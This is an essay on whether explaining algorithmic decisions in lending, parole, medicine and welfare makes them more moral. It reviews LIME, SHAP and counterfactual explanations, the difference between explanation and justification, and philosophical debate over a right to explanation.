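# Whether explaining algorithmic decisions makes them more moral, and who holds power when only some can see the reasoning

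## What it means to explain an algorithmic decision, and who sees the explanation

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people, or to produce scores and recommendations that an organisation acts on. Banks use these systems to assess loan applications, employers use them to sort CVs, and public agencies apply them to benefit claims. Courts in the United States consult them on whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Many of these systems rely on machine learning, in which a program fits the decision rule to records of past cases instead of developers writing it by hand. The resulting rule can predict well even though nobody, including its developers, can follow how it turns a person's details into a score.

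That difficulty has produced a research field called "explainable AI". *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to a 2016 call from DARPA, the US military's research agency, for systems that people could understand and trust. Much of the interest in the field is moral. Many people think that someone whom a bank turns down or a court keeps in prison deserves to know why, and that an explanation would make the decision ethically better. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what counts as an explanation and who sees it.

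### One refused loan

Tajouri and colleagues use the case of a woman who applies for a loan. She has a monthly income of 900 euros, a stable job and two recent defaults on earlier debts. The lender enters these facts into a model trained on past borrowers, which gives her a score of 0.8, an estimate of the probability that she will fail to repay. If the lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.6, it refuses her. The lender, not the model, chose that cut-off and decided that a high score means a refusal rather than, say, a smaller loan.

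The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The lender is the decision-maker, the organisation that uses the system and is answerable for the decision. The decision reader is whoever sees the system's output, with any reasoning behind it, and turns it into a decision or an account of one. Several people may share this role. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a machine-learning system into six roles. In its loan scenario, customer-facing staff receive the score, but more senior employees have already decided how the lender will use it. The employee who tells the applicant the result may know little beyond it.

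Explanations of a single refusal can differ a lot between audiences. In Tajouri and colleagues' examples, the developers get a ranking of influences on the score, with recent defaults at the top, plus an accuracy figure and a warning that one kind of error remains common among applicants under 30 with low but stable incomes. The applicant gets a sentence about a missed card payment and an income below the required level, or just the advice to earn 100 euros more a month. The applicant's version doesn't mention the common error, which a 28-year-old on a low income would presumably want to know about.

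*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) examined how organisations used explanation methods and found that most deployments served the engineers who debug the model. The people the model affected mostly got nothing from them.

### Secret models and complicated models

A black-box model is one that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out two unrelated reasons for this: the model may be too complicated for anyone to understand, or its owner may keep it secret.

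COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, draws on more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it. A deep neural network is so complicated that even if its owner published every number inside it, possibly millions of them, a refused applicant still wouldn't understand the decision. Some models are both secret and complicated.

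A court or legislature can force a company to disclose a secret formula, but it can't make a neural network simple. Secrecy also hides the reasoning only from outsiders, since somebody always knows the formula, whereas a complicated enough model may be opaque to everyone.

### Four ways to explain a score

The most direct way to explain a score is to compute it with a model that people can read. Tajouri and colleagues give a credit formula of this kind, with the inputs on suitable scales: risk score = 0.5 × recent defaults − 0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history. More defaults raise the score, and more income or a better history lowers it. The lender doesn't need to produce a separate explanation, because it used this formula to compute the score.

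For a black-box model, the usual substitute is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what actually produced the output. A readable model is faithful because it serves as its own explanation, but post-hoc explanations can fall well short of this.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best-known post-hoc methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It relies on the fact that a small enough stretch of a curve looks nearly straight. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs each through the black box and notes the scores. Then it fits a simple linear formula to those results, counting a copy more heavily the more it resembles the real application. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that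 minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, π sets how much weight a copy gets for being close to the applicant, L measures how badly g imitates f in that neighbourhood, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For one refused applicant the output might be: local score = 0.7 × recent defaults − 0.3 × income + 0.2 × age.

The LIME formula looks just like the readable credit formula, which probably causes confusion. But nobody used the LIME formula to make a decision. It approximates how the black box behaves for people similar to one applicant, and the next applicant would get a different approximation. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) explain why geometrically in *Justifiability and AI*. A straight line can touch a curve at one point, but it cannot approximate the curve well everywhere.

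SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, divides the credit for a score among the inputs. The rule of division comes from game theory, and Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the ride costs 10 dollars and Bob adds another 10. If Bob books first it costs 15, because his passenger rating is worse, and Alice adds 5. Averaging over the two orders gives Alice a share of 7.50 and Bob a share of 12.50, which together make up the 20-dollar fare. SHAP treats the inputs as passengers. It starts from the model's average score, brings in the applicant's details one at a time, notes how far each one moves the prediction, and averages over every possible order. (The number of combinations doubles with each extra input, so in practice the software usually approximates.) Lundberg and Lee proved that,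 among methods that explain a score by adding up contributions, only this division meets three conditions:

- The contributions add up to the model's actual output.
- An input that is absent gets no credit.
- If the model changes so that an input matters more, that input's credit does not fall.

The score for the woman on 900 euros a month is 0.4 (average score) + 0.3 (defaults) + 0.2 (low income) − 0.1 (stable job) = 0.8. The last three figures explain how her score differs from the average, not how far it is from the cut-off. In a linear model with unrelated inputs, each contribution is the input's weight times the input's difference from its average. Someone with an exactly average income therefore gets a zero for income, however heavily the model weighs it.

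A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way, without trying to describe the model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and is refused a loan, but would have got it on £45,000. The applicant with two defaults might be told, "With an income of 1,200 euros and no defaults in the past year, you would have been approved." A computer finds these statements by trying different inputs, usually looking for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. The lender does not have to disclose the formula, or even understand it. But several counterfactuals can be true of one refusal, so somebody has to choose which of them the applicant hears.

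### Explaining a decision and justifying it

All four methods concern how the score came about. An applicant who asks why they were refused may instead want a justification, meaning reasons that show a decision or system to be right or acceptable, whether or not those reasons caused the output. Tajouri and colleagues build their framework on this difference, and *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what a record of a decision has to preserve, matches it to the legal distinction between how and why.

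Tajouri and colleagues give an example of a justification in one of their dialogues, where a lender defends refusing a loan. The lender cites its policy, based on national credit rules, of not lending to people whose debts exceed 45 per cent of their income. It says the policy is meant to keep borrowers out of unmanageable debt. The applicant replies that a new permanent job ought to count. They are now arguing about the rule and its purpose, so a SHAP breakdown would not help either of them.

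Philosophers draw a related distinction between normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, and motivating reasons, which are the ones someone in fact acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it. If the minister introduces it to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that is her motivating reason, and it does nothing to justify the tax, though the tax may still be a good idea.

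A model has no motives, so the second term applies only loosely. The nearest equivalent is whatever in the data and the formula produced the score, together with the lender's reasons for relying on it. A decision can still have a justification that doesn't show how the model produced the score. For example, two recent defaults may be a good reason to refuse someone a loan even if the score in fact depended on something irrelevant that tends to accompany defaults.

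### Changing the next decision or challenging the last one

Someone refused a loan might use an explanation to get one next year, or to get the refusal reversed. Recourse is the ability to get a better decision next time by changing something about oneself or one's situation. Contestability means having information good enough to demand that a past decision be reviewed or revoked. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, stress that recourse is cooperative while contesting is adversarial. A job applicant seeking recourse who learns that one more internship would have secured an interview accepts the screening model as it is and looks for an internship. An applicant who contests the decision suspects it was wrong, and the decision-maker may not want to help anyone prove that.

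An applicant who is told that her income is 300 euros short can try to raise it. If she instead finds that the lender's file shows two defaults she never had, she has grounds for a complaint and no reason to change anything herself. Huang and Grote count information as sufficient if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, so she does not have to prove the error at the outset.

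People need more than grounds to contest a decision. *Record Sufficiency* notes that they cannot contest a rule or an input that nobody recorded, and that even a complete record gives them no right to a hearing. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) expects the individual and the decision-maker to settle most disputes by negotiation rather than before a judge, and the outcome then depends heavily on what the individual knows.

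### What "more moral" could mean

The philosophers Muralidharan and Savulescu list the goals that people commonly hope to reach by opening algorithms to scrutiny: procedural fairness, trustworthiness, contestability, and the ability to plan around the system's decisions. These are different goods, and an explanation might deliver one without the others. The claim that explanations make decisions more moral is really at least four claims:

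- Outcomes become fairer. Fewer people who would have repaid get a refusal, and the mistakes do not fall mainly on one group. One can test this by comparing decisions made with and without explanations.
- The procedure becomes fairer. The decision-maker applies the same rules to everyone, relies on relevant considerations, and lets people answer what it holds against them.
- The decision subject gains autonomy. She can plan, and she can speak up for herself. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses the term informed self-advocacy for being able to represent one's interests to decision-makers, follow their rules and hold them to account.
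- The decision-maker uses its power more legitimately. It decides on grounds that the people under its power could reasonably accept, and it has to answer for them.

A decision can seem fair in its procedure but not in its outcome, or the reverse, as two medical examples from Babic and colleagues show. Suppose coin flips decide the order of a queue for donor organs, and by chance all 50 white patients land ahead of all 50 black patients. The procedure favoured nobody, but the result is still troubling. Now suppose a hospital treats the sickest patients first, notices that most of them are white, and switches halfway through to treating the poorest first. The final numbers may be balanced, but patients could fairly object to the change of rule.

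An explanation can affect a person's autonomy whether or not the decision is fair. Clear advice on how to raise a credit score helps the person who receives it, even if the score is biased. It also gives the lender a way to steer what she does, a worry Huang and Grote mention about recourse in general.

### Who can see the reasoning

The remaining variable is access, and there are three situations to compare.

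In one arrangement, everyone sees the reasoning because the decision-maker uses a model simple enough to read and publishes it. Rudin compares such a model with COMPAS. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors at any age. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. On records from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. A defendant could work out the prediction by hand and object to how it was made, for instance to the use of age and sex.

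In another arrangement, only the decision maker sees the reasoning. A lender might keep a readable formula in-house, or give its staff a breakdown of each score, and send the applicant only two lines. Tomsett and colleagues mention one motive, the fear that applicants who understand a system will game it, and Wachter and colleagues add trade secrets and the privacy of other people. The staff then know more about the applicant's case than she does. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of unequal knowledge among the risks that designers of explanations should consider. The decision maker may also lack important information. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many of the judges who receive its scores do not know that.

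In the last case, nobody can read the reasoning and someone interprets the output, as when a lender uses a large neural network and an analyst runs LIME or SHAP on it. With LIME, the analyst has to set how many inputs the explanation may mention and how similar a copy must be to count as close. With counterfactuals, the analyst can usually choose among several true ones. The philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh use the term "explanation hacking" for choosing the explanation that suits the party giving it. The applicant sees only one explanation and has no way of knowing what the others would have contained.

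## Arguments that explaining a decision does not make it more moral

An applicant shown one of many possible explanations might reasonably ask for a fuller and more faithful one. Several philosophers doubt that even a perfect explanation would make the decision more ethical. Their arguments differ widely, and one supports a stricter rule for lenders than most advocates of explanation propose.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

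The most general version comes from Babic and colleagues. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Explaining how a system arrived at its output is different from justifying the output or the use of the system.
2. Using a system is ethical if there is an acceptable moral justification for how it distributes expected benefits and harms.
3. People can understand a system completely and still lack such a justification. So explanation is not sufficient.
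4. People can have such a justification without understanding how the system works. So explanation is not necessary.
5. With today's large black-box models, post-hoc methods do not reveal how the output came about anyway.
6. What decision-makers owe decision subjects is therefore a justification.

Two medical cases support the middle steps. In one, a neural network estimates from a patient's health records when he will die. Researchers at Stanford built something similar for palliative care, predicting death within three to twelve months. The moral problem is whether to tell the patient, since the news could upend the time he has left, and explaining how the network reached its estimate doesn't help settle that. In the other case, an algorithm ranks patients waiting for donor organs. The main worry is whether the resulting distribution of organs is acceptable, which people can only decide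 through moral argument about need, benefit and equal treatment.

Two further cases are about trust. In the first, which is hypothetical, a simple, fully transparent algorithm ranks patients for organ transplants by accepted criteria, but cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Seeing how it works makes people trust it less. The second is paracetamol, which doctors and patients have relied on for decades although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Doctors and patients trust it because of clinical trials and because they believe regulators care about patient safety.

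The red car case establishes that explanation is not sufficient, but it also shows why explanation is useful. Patients distrust this algorithm because they can read it. If the same rule were hidden in a neural network, drivers of red cars would move down the queue and quite possibly nobody would notice. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that understanding a system can be enough to make someone distrust it. This concession is important because people who find a bad rule can demand its removal. A smoke alarm is worth having even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving a fire, and explanations might make decisions more moral in the same way.

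Paracetamol is quite different from a credit score. Researchers test a drug by giving it to some patients and a placebo to others, then comparing the two groups. A lender that uses a cut-off never finds out which of the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its records can look good even if many refusals were mistakes. A patient can also tell whether her headache has gone, but a refused applicant gets no such feedback.

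Of the four senses of "more moral", the argument works best for fair outcomes, because nobody can tell from a model's formula whether the sickest patients should go first. It works less well for fair procedure. If a fair procedure has to rely on relevant considerations, then how the output came about is part of what needs justifying, and the separation in step 1 breaks down. Babic and colleagues leave open whether a justification should appeal to the process, the results or both, and suspect that the answer varies by field. The argument offers little on autonomy, since even an excellent justification for a cut-off doesn't tell an applicant how close she was to it.

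### Reasons found after the fact

The complaint about post-hoc methods in step 5 is older than the rest of the argument. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, compare these methods to a court clerk. A judge denies a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the clerk why. The clerk doesn't know, so he looks over the morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner he was denied parole for lacking one. The pattern is real, but the judge may never have thought about diplomas. The clerk could also have found that everyone who got parole was wearing a blue T-shirt. People would laugh at that explanation because they know roughly how judges think. An explanation method has no such background knowledge, so it can rate the diploma and the T-shirt as equally good explanations.

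The prisoner wanted the judge's motivating reason. A post-hoc method seems to offer the equivalent for a model, but it supplies only a pattern consistent with the output. That pattern may happen to be a normative reason too, as the diploma may be, but the method doesn't check for moral relevance. Babic and colleagues therefore conclude that such methods appear to offer motivating reasons but provide normative ones at most. They describe a patient, Tom, who wants to know why he is so far down the queue for a kidney. A LIME or SHAP breakdown doesn't reliably identify what put him there, and it doesn't explain why it is right for others to go first.

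The clerk comparison is a little unfair. The clerk only looks at decisions the judge has already made, whereas LIME runs hundreds of altered applications through the model. A clerk who could have the judge decide hundreds of altered cases would learn quite a lot about how she decides. So calling all post-hoc explanations rationalisations goes too far, and the faithfulness of each one is something to measure.

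An approximate explanation can harm someone who relies on it. Babic and Cohen invent a law school that admits students based on their admission-test scores and undergraduate grade averages, and they generate data for 150 applicants. A linear rule misclassifies nine applicants, and a small neural network misclassifies six. The school adopts the network and explains it with a straight line that fits well near the average applicant. Someone with a very high test score of 175 would conclude from the line that a grade average of 3.0 is enough, when the network requires about 3.4. LIME would fit a new line near her scores, but two applicants who compare notes may then find that the school has given them incompatible rules. This part of the critique concerns autonomy, and it seems right, because an applicant who plans around a false rule can be worse off than one who knows she doesn't know the rule.

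In their 2023 article, Babic and Cohen also argue against the conclusion they reached three years later with Savulescu. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had suggested that a bank could give a refused applicant any legitimate reason that fits the data, whether or not it was the actual one. Babic and Cohen reject this, using the example of a man whose date turns him down, saying she only dates men over six feet. He later sees her with a man who is five foot eight. Hearing that height is a permissible reason wouldn't satisfy him, because it wasn't her actual reason.

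Their more serious example is a racist judge who gives Black defendants harsher sentences and always cites their lack of remorse. Lack of remorse may be a good reason for a harsher sentence, but the judge never uses it against white defendants.

That example is a problem for the later paper too. Babic and colleagues have a partial answer, since they would have people examine the pattern of results as well as the stated reasons, and the pattern would expose the judge. But only someone who can see all the sentences could find that pattern, and each defendant sees only one. Between the two papers, the writers seem to have changed their view mainly about what is feasible. In 2023 they recommended models that people can read as the alternative. In 2026 they still favour such models where they work, but doubt that developers will give up large ones, or that a readable substitute always exists for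 images and other complex data.

### Which decisions need explaining

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the demand for explainable AI wrongly applies to the system as a whole rather than to particular decisions. When his daughter hits her brother, he expects her to explain herself because she hurt someone. When she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why, he doesn't mind. It would be silly to conclude from the hitting that children must be able to explain everything they do.

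The same goes for software. All that matters about a bank's fraud detector is how well it performs, even if it can be annoying when it blocks a card until the customer confirms a payment. When a program classifies a mole as possibly cancerous, the only consequence is a biopsy, and dermatologists can't fully describe what a malignant mole looks like either.

Robbins still counts refusing a loan among the decisions that need an explanation, and he infers that opaque machine learning should not be used to make them. He also describes a dilemma he calls a Catch-22. To check a model's explanation, a loan officer has to know which considerations are acceptable. But if she knows that, someone could write those considerations into an ordinary program, and there is no need for machine learning.

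The Catch-22 doesn't rule out machine learning. As Babic and colleagues reply, a law school might agree that only test scores and grades should count and still need data to find out how much weight each deserves. A lender can fit such weights to its past loans, using a formula that anyone can read. The objection to opaque models still holds, however, because it depends only on the claim that a person must be able to check the grounds of a harmful decision.

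Robbins thinks the purpose of an explanation is to let a human being, here the loan officer, accept, challenge or overrule the output, whereas an applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio was too high may not know whether it really was. His argument is therefore about fair procedure and answerability, and only incidentally about the applicant's autonomy. He mentions her interest in changing the result as a separate ethical goal.

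He also gives an example of an unfair outcome that explanations would miss. The mole classifier performed worse on dark skin, but skin colour wasn't one of its grounds for calling a mole benign, so an account of those grounds wouldn't reveal the problem. To find it, someone has to compare error rates between groups.

### Whether anyone could supply the explanation

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, starts from what people hope an explanation will help them do: judge whether a decision was fair, have some control over their own affairs, and see whether a system harms society more widely. For these purposes, an explanation must at least identify a difference maker, a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way.

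Knowing the reason for a decision is often not enough to judge whether it is fair. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. She can use that fact if she wants to be approved in a few years. To judge whether the bank is fair, she also needs to know why loan history matters. It may be evidence of responsible borrowing, or it may just reflect affluence, in which case the rule favours people who are already well off.

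A right to explanation then runs into three difficulties, according to Taylor:

- Engineers may not be able to extract difference makers reliably from complex models.
- Reasons in the fuller sense may not exist, since asking a model for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained.
- If companies did have to provide such reasons, they would face more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to bank managers. That is a heavy burden, and a right has to be important enough to justify the burden it creates (a test that Taylor takes from Vredenburgh).

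How serious these difficulties are depends on the case. For a loan decision with a few dozen named inputs, a computer can find which inputs made a difference by changing them, as counterfactual methods do. The cloud comparison leaves out the people at the bank, who had reasons for predicting defaults, collecting loan histories and setting the cut-off where they did. Taylor grants that a system may have reasons by proxy in this sense, but answers that companies usually hide them. A court or legislature can end that secrecy, however. The third difficulty seems the most serious, although some readers will think that banks should have faced more scrutiny all along.

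Taylor proposes to judge automated decisions by their outcomes instead. In 2020, automated calculations replaced final exams for many British school students and took each school's expected performance into account, which lowered grades for students at weaker schools. If one looks only at outcomes, that pattern is enough to condemn the system. But a student might well complain that her grade depended on how others at her school had done, and she can't make that complaint without knowing the rule. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well information about outcomes would serve fairness and autonomy. It plainly serves fair outcomes and can expose harm to society at large, but it is close to useless for an individual who wants to know what to do next.

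Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, are also sceptical about a right. They consider several versions:

- a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained;
- a right grounded in public reason, roughly the idea that those in power must justify themselves in terms that citizens can accept;
- a right to a general account of a whole decision-making system.

Karlan and Kugelberg argue that in most cases a right to an explanation would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to achieve what people want from it. For example, if an ombudsman re-examined every refused loan, a letter of explanation might add nothing. If the lender used a network that nobody can read, it could not honestly explain its refusals. And if the lender refused too many women, a table of refusal rates would show this sooner than letters to individual applicants. They also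 see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy.

They grant that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that they are rare, because without explanations nobody would find them, however many there were. Rarity wouldn't be decisive either, since the right to a defence lawyer is valuable even though most people never need one. The argument does show that a legislature could often secure fairer outcomes more cheaply by other means.

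### Putting a justification in place of an explanation

Muralidharan and Savulescu claim that justification does everything people want from transparency, and does it at least as well. They imagine a black-box model paired with a second model that writes an argument for each recommendation. The argument need not match how the black box reached the recommendation.

Their main example is Dave, who has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would take away his enjoyment of food, which in his culture is much of what makes life worth living. The system recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnic group. His doctor, Susan, had leaned towards chemotherapy because she overlooked how much food matters to him. If she learns only that ethnicity influenced the output, she may reject good advice because it looks racist. If she learns from the second model what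 Dave in particular would lose through chemotherapy, she can see her mistake.

An explanation that lists a model's inputs can be accurate without helping anyone judge whether the decision was right, because the inputs often stand in for the things that make a decision right.

Muralidharan and Savulescu also consider an awkward case. A bank refuses a loan to Sam, who is black and has a credit score of 680, and says this is because his score is below 720. It tends to refuse comparable white applicants only at around 660. Either standard would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everybody. Muralidharan and Savulescu agree that Sam suffers an injustice, but they want auditors to find it by comparing the stated justifications across cases, and they think reading the model would not settle the matter. Past injustice has affected people's incomes and savings, so even a lender that cares only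 about repayment will rely on race or on something correlated with it. They accept that a lender could use race this way and be procedurally fair, though not fair overall. Many people will take that as a reason to reject their account of procedural fairness.

The audit works if every letter cites a threshold. Suppose instead that the bank rejects Sam in a letter that mentions his credit score, but approves a white applicant with the same score in a letter that mentions his steady job. Both reasons are respectable, and they don't contradict each other. The racist judge used the same method. An auditor could find the bias by comparing approval rates for similar applicants, but then the justifications would contribute very little.

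Someone also has to be able to check a justification. Muralidharan and Savulescu expect that a model defending a wrong decision will usually have to invent a fact or make a bad inference, which a competent reader can spot, though they admit that readers may miss it. Babic and colleagues, Savulescu among them, are sceptical of letting machines write moral justifications at all. They value justification partly as a check on power, because others can challenge the grounds that a decision-maker has to state, but they acknowledge that it can also merely placate people.

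Justifying a decision makes a lender's power more legitimate only if somebody independent of the lender can find out whether it applies its rules to everyone. An applicant who hears that the lender never lends to people with debts above 45 per cent of income can check whether her own debts exceed that limit, but not whether the lender applies it to everyone else.

### People are hard to read too

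Much of the case for justification relies on a comparison with people. An American appeals court reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and doesn't normally ask what actually led her to the decision, which she may not know herself. People judge a loan officer by his stated grounds and whether he applies them consistently, without examining his thought process, and it seems unfair to ask more of software. Zerilli and colleagues raised the possibility of such a double standard in 2019, and Muralidharan and Savulescu cite them in making this complaint.

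As Taylor reports their view, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the double standard that automated systems should be more transparent than people. Babic and Cohen provide one argument for this by appealing to the principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Judges often cannot report their true motives, so the law requires less of them. A lender with a readable formula can report exactly what produced a score, so it can't be excused on the same grounds.

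The blue T-shirt example shows another difference between human and algorithmic decisions. People know a lot about how other people reason, so they can discount a silly explanation of a judge's decision. They have much less to go on with a neural network, which may well depend on something no human would think of. A flaw in a model also affects every applicant it scores, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants he handles. Courts also consider motives to some extent. Babic and colleagues note that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, however good the written opinion.

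So the double standard seems defensible, at least for fair procedure. But the argument from what is possible only works where a readable model would be good enough. Where none would, a lender can say an explanation is impossible, just as a judge can, and the question becomes whether to use an opaque model for that decision at all. Babic and Cohen oppose a general ban, but tentatively suggest that a ban may be appropriate where democratic freedoms or procedural justice are at stake.

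### Good on average

People may still need an explanation when a decision comes from a highly accurate system. If a lender's model is right 99 per cent of the time, it makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and the lender can quote the same accuracy figure to those 100 people as to everyone else. Muralidharan and Savulescu say that if a parole board relies on a psychiatrist with an excellent record, the prisoner will still want to know how it could be true that he is dangerous. They also argue that a system that is right 80 per cent of the time should sometimes prevail over one that is right 99 per cent of the time, if the less accurate system comes with a sound reason why the other has gone wrong in that case.

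A justification can't always be enough to challenge a decision, although they think it is. Suppose the file of the woman with 900 euros a month contains defaults she never had, and the lender's letter accurately cites only her low income. If her income alone would not have led to a refusal, the decision was wrong, and she can't discover this unless someone tells her that the defaults tipped the score.

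Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates those duties. If so, a lender could make the correct decision about a loan applicant and still wrong her.

Accuracy figures also tend to describe the system alone, whereas in practice someone acts on its advice. Suppose Susan knows that the system is more reliable than she is, but it gives her no reasons. It recommends palliative care, she disagrees, and she finds no mistake when she rechecks her reasoning. She can learn from the system's record how often it errs in general, but not how often it errs when a careful doctor disagrees. If she always defers, her knowledge of the patient goes unused, and if she overrules the system whenever she feels sure, she will give Dave the wrong treatment.

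Robbins describes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster on average. He says it cannot cause harm, because if it misses an arrest, the caller is no worse off than without it. But a footnote records the philosopher Seumas Miller's worry that operators may come to assume there is no arrest unless the software reports one. The software could then cause the death of a patient whose arrest an operator would have recognised without it, even if it saves more lives overall. Explaining each output might help operators notice when the software is wrong, but a convincing explanation might also make them defer to it more.

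## Arguments that people are owed reasons they can use

A doctor or an emergency operator who doubts the software can overrule it, but the person the decision is about usually can't, and she may know only the result. Several philosophers think this gives her a claim to an explanation, even if the system is accurate and the staff use it sensibly.

### Josef K. and the Washington teachers

Vredenburgh's *The right to explanation* gives the most developed argument for such a claim. It begins with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which police officers arrest Josef K. on his thirtieth birthday without knowing the charge. He spends a year moving through the justice system, and nobody tells him what he is accused of or how the court works. On the eve of his next birthday, officials take him away and execute him.

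K.'s punishment seems arbitrary because he didn't know the rules he would have had to follow to avoid it. It also seems inevitable because he can't show that he is innocent of an unnamed crime. He has no say in the rules either. Even if the court convicted only people who had broken its rules, they could still object that they hadn't known what the rules were.

Vredenburgh gives a similar example from Washington, D.C. In 2009 the city introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers that it used in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

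The argument applies to human decisions as well as algorithmic ones. K. has the same complaint as the teachers, though the bureaucracy he faces is run entirely by people. So the argument doesn't need a double standard for humans and machines.

### When an interest becomes a right

Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats rights as limits on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. Because these limits are a burden, a proposed right has to pass a test:

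- It protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat.
- It protects that interest better than the alternatives would.
- Its cost is tolerable, meaning that nobody affected by it, including the decision-makers, could reasonably reject it.

The interest here is informed self-advocacy, which consists of representation, agency and accountability. A loan applicant has representation if she can persuade the lender to change its rules to count new permanent jobs. She has agency if she can pay off a debt knowing that it will affect the lender's decision, and accountability if she can get a false default removed from her file. Agency depends partly on accountability, because it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for something if an error that nobody will fix can undo the work.

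Institutions can owe people explanations that a friend who declines to lend money doesn't. In a hierarchical institution, a few people have the authority to set standards and apply them to everyone else, and knowledge of the rules and the relevant facts is scattered among many people. Those in charge may act for bad reasons, or may not know what the people below them need. Vredenburgh thinks the resulting complaints are strong enough to support a right to an explanation when people can't reasonably avoid the institution. A court can force people to attend, and a credit system can be unavoidable in practice because people need loans to study or buy a home.

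The requirement that an explanation do better than the alternatives is harder to meet. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for. Every employer used a personality test, and every one turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, was able to file a discrimination complaint with a piece of evidence and no explanation.

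Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful sign of it. That is true, but it may show only that the other applicants need a lawyer. An expert with good evidence could often hold the employer accountable without an explanation. The reply is more convincing for representation and agency, since people can't comment on a rule or follow it without knowing what it is.

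### What the explanation would contain

Vredenburgh thinks people need two kinds of explanation, but usually not the decision-maker's motivating reasons. A rule-based normative explanation states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, which helps with representation and accountability. A rule-based causal explanation combines the rule with general facts about what causes the result it rewards, which helps with agency.

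American rule-making illustrates the normative kind. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on repealing net neutrality, which required internet providers to treat all data equally. If it had only asked people whether providers should have to do this, many wouldn't have understood the question or known what to consider. American agencies therefore publish the need for a proposed rule, their authority to make it and their reasons for it, so that people have something to respond to.

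Causal explanations describe what generally enables people to repay loans, whereas the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues propose describe what would have changed one applicant's score. Causal explanations are meant partly to discourage gaming. If a university ranking rewards gyms, universities can build gyms without making their students any better off, but advice about what improves student welfare encourages them to improve it. However, an applicant who becomes better at repaying may still get a bad score if the model relies on something that is only correlated with repayment, so she also needs to know the rule, and the rule has to be accurate.

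A simple explanation may leave out what matters, and only experts may be able to use a detailed one. Tailoring an explanation to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that decision-makers give high-level descriptions of their rules and that people get free help from experts and advocates. A lender could keep using a complicated model while explaining its decisions with a simpler one that it has tested against the original.

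Knowing how a system works in general is sometimes enough for people to correct its mistakes. The Australian government used software to detect welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. A fruit picker who earned everything in summer and claimed benefits in winter would appear to have had an income while claiming. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistake in their own cases without a detailed explanation of how the software had produced each notice.

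Others need somebody to talk to. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". Previously they could have phoned a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. Free experts can also compare cases, which would have helped with the racist judge whose individual sentences all looked respectable. As a rule of thumb, American regulators see a sign of discrimination when an employer hires half the applicants from the most successful group but less than 40 per cent of those from a protected group. The employer then has to justify its procedure.

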